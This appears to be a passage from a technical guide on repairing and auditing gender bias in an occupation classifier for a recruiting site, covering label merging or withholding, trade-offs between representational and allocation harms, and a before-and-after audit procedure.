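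Each of these changes requires retraining the network and then every classifier that uses it. Retraining makes most sense for a model with many uses, or for a product such as "similar candidates" that shows people the distances directly.

### Changing or withholding labels

Some repairs change what the system is allowed to output. A site could merge the labels "attorney" and "paralegal" into "legal professional", which would end the confusion between them but also leave recruiters unable to search for paralegals.

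It could also leave the label blank when the classifier is unsure, but members of the rare class are more likely to be left blank. In the bell-curve example at 21 to 1, requiring 90% confidence would leave 67% of paralegals and 8% of attorneys without a label. Another 28% of paralegals would still be labelled attorneys. If searches skip people without labels, the allocation harm remains.

A recruiting site would do better to ask its members to choose their own occupation, or to confirm a suggestion before anyone else sees it. This avoids most wrong labels and lets people describe themselves. Photo libraries and systems that process old records usually can't ask the people they label.

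### When reducing one harm worsens another

Removing a label can reduce one kind of representation harm and increase another. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* gives several examples:

- Removing tags such as "man" and "woman" stops software from treating gender as something visible. But naming a group can bring recognition of injustices it has suffered, so removing the tag can erase the group.
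- Removing tags for religious or cultural objects prevents demeaning mistakes, but the software then fails to recognise those objects at all.
- Tumblr banned "adult content", a category that includes pictures demeaning to women. The ban also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.
- Making the tags on pictures of Black and white football players equally distributed counters stereotypes, but it can also deny that race affects the players' lives.

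According to the paper, the choice should depend on how the system is used. A social media platform might remove a tag that could demean people. Developers of software that describes pictures to blind users might keep it, because leaving a group out could be worse for those users than an occasional wrong tag. For example, if a photo library dropped the tag "nurse" to avoid mislabelling women doctors, it would also stop recognising nurses.

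Repairing an allocation harm can also create a representation harm. Return to the classifier that infers gender from pronouns and uses the different ratios of attorneys to paralegals among women (8.3 to 1) and men (75 to 1). The table shows what happens with $d = 2$ if the developer applies the single correction of 3.03 to everyone:

| Group | Labelled "paralegal" before | Labelled "paralegal" after |
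|---|---|---|
| Women paralegals | 48% | 93% |
| Men paralegals | 12% | 64% |
| Women attorneys | 2% | 29% |
| Men attorneys | 0.08% | 5% |

The site now correctly labels far more paralegals, but it presents 29% of women attorneys as paralegals. An auditor who checked only paralegals would call the repair a success. Correcting separately for each gender would result in 84% of paralegals and 16% of attorneys being labeled "paralegal" for both genders, but the site would need each person's gender when it assigns the label. Weighting the 56 groups equally in training is meant to achieve the same result without needing gender at that point.

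### A before-and-after check

The auditor should run the old and new systems on the same people, none of whom appear in the training data, even as near-copies or as sources for synthetic biographies. The check has four parts:

| Part | What to compare before and after | Signs of a bad repair |
|---|---|---|
| Confusions | The confusion matrix for each gender, and the share of "paralegal" labels that are right | Paralegals gain, but related occupations lose more than the site agreed to accept |
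| Selections | Who gets the available places in real past searches, by group and qualification | Labels improve but the same people fill the places |
| Depiction | How often women and men get a lower-status label, and which labels have disappeared | More women attorneys appear as paralegals, or an occupation vanishes |
| Features | The accuracy of a balanced head on the vectors, and each person's nearest neighbours | Only the head has improved, although other products use the same vectors |

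For confusions, the auditor should count, in addition to the totals, how many people's labels went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. A net gain of 100 correctly labelled paralegals could mean that the repair fixed 110 labels and broke 10, or that it fixed 200 and broke 100. In the second case, the auditor should look at who lost a correct label.

To check the features, the auditor should compare any change in distance with the change for unrelated occupations, because retraining can stretch or shrink all distances at once. If the repair only adjusted scores, the feature vectors are unchanged, so the auditor can skip this comparison, but any list of "similar candidates" is as distorted as before.

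The site should decide how many extra errors on attorneys it will accept before anyone sees the results, because almost any trade-off is easy to justify afterwards. If the repair involved training, the auditor should test several versions trained with different random starts, because a gain measured on a few dozen male paralegals may disappear when the model is next retrained. The site should also repeat the check when its membership changes. A correction designed for five attorneys per paralegal will mislabel too many attorneys as paralegals if the ratio rises to 20.
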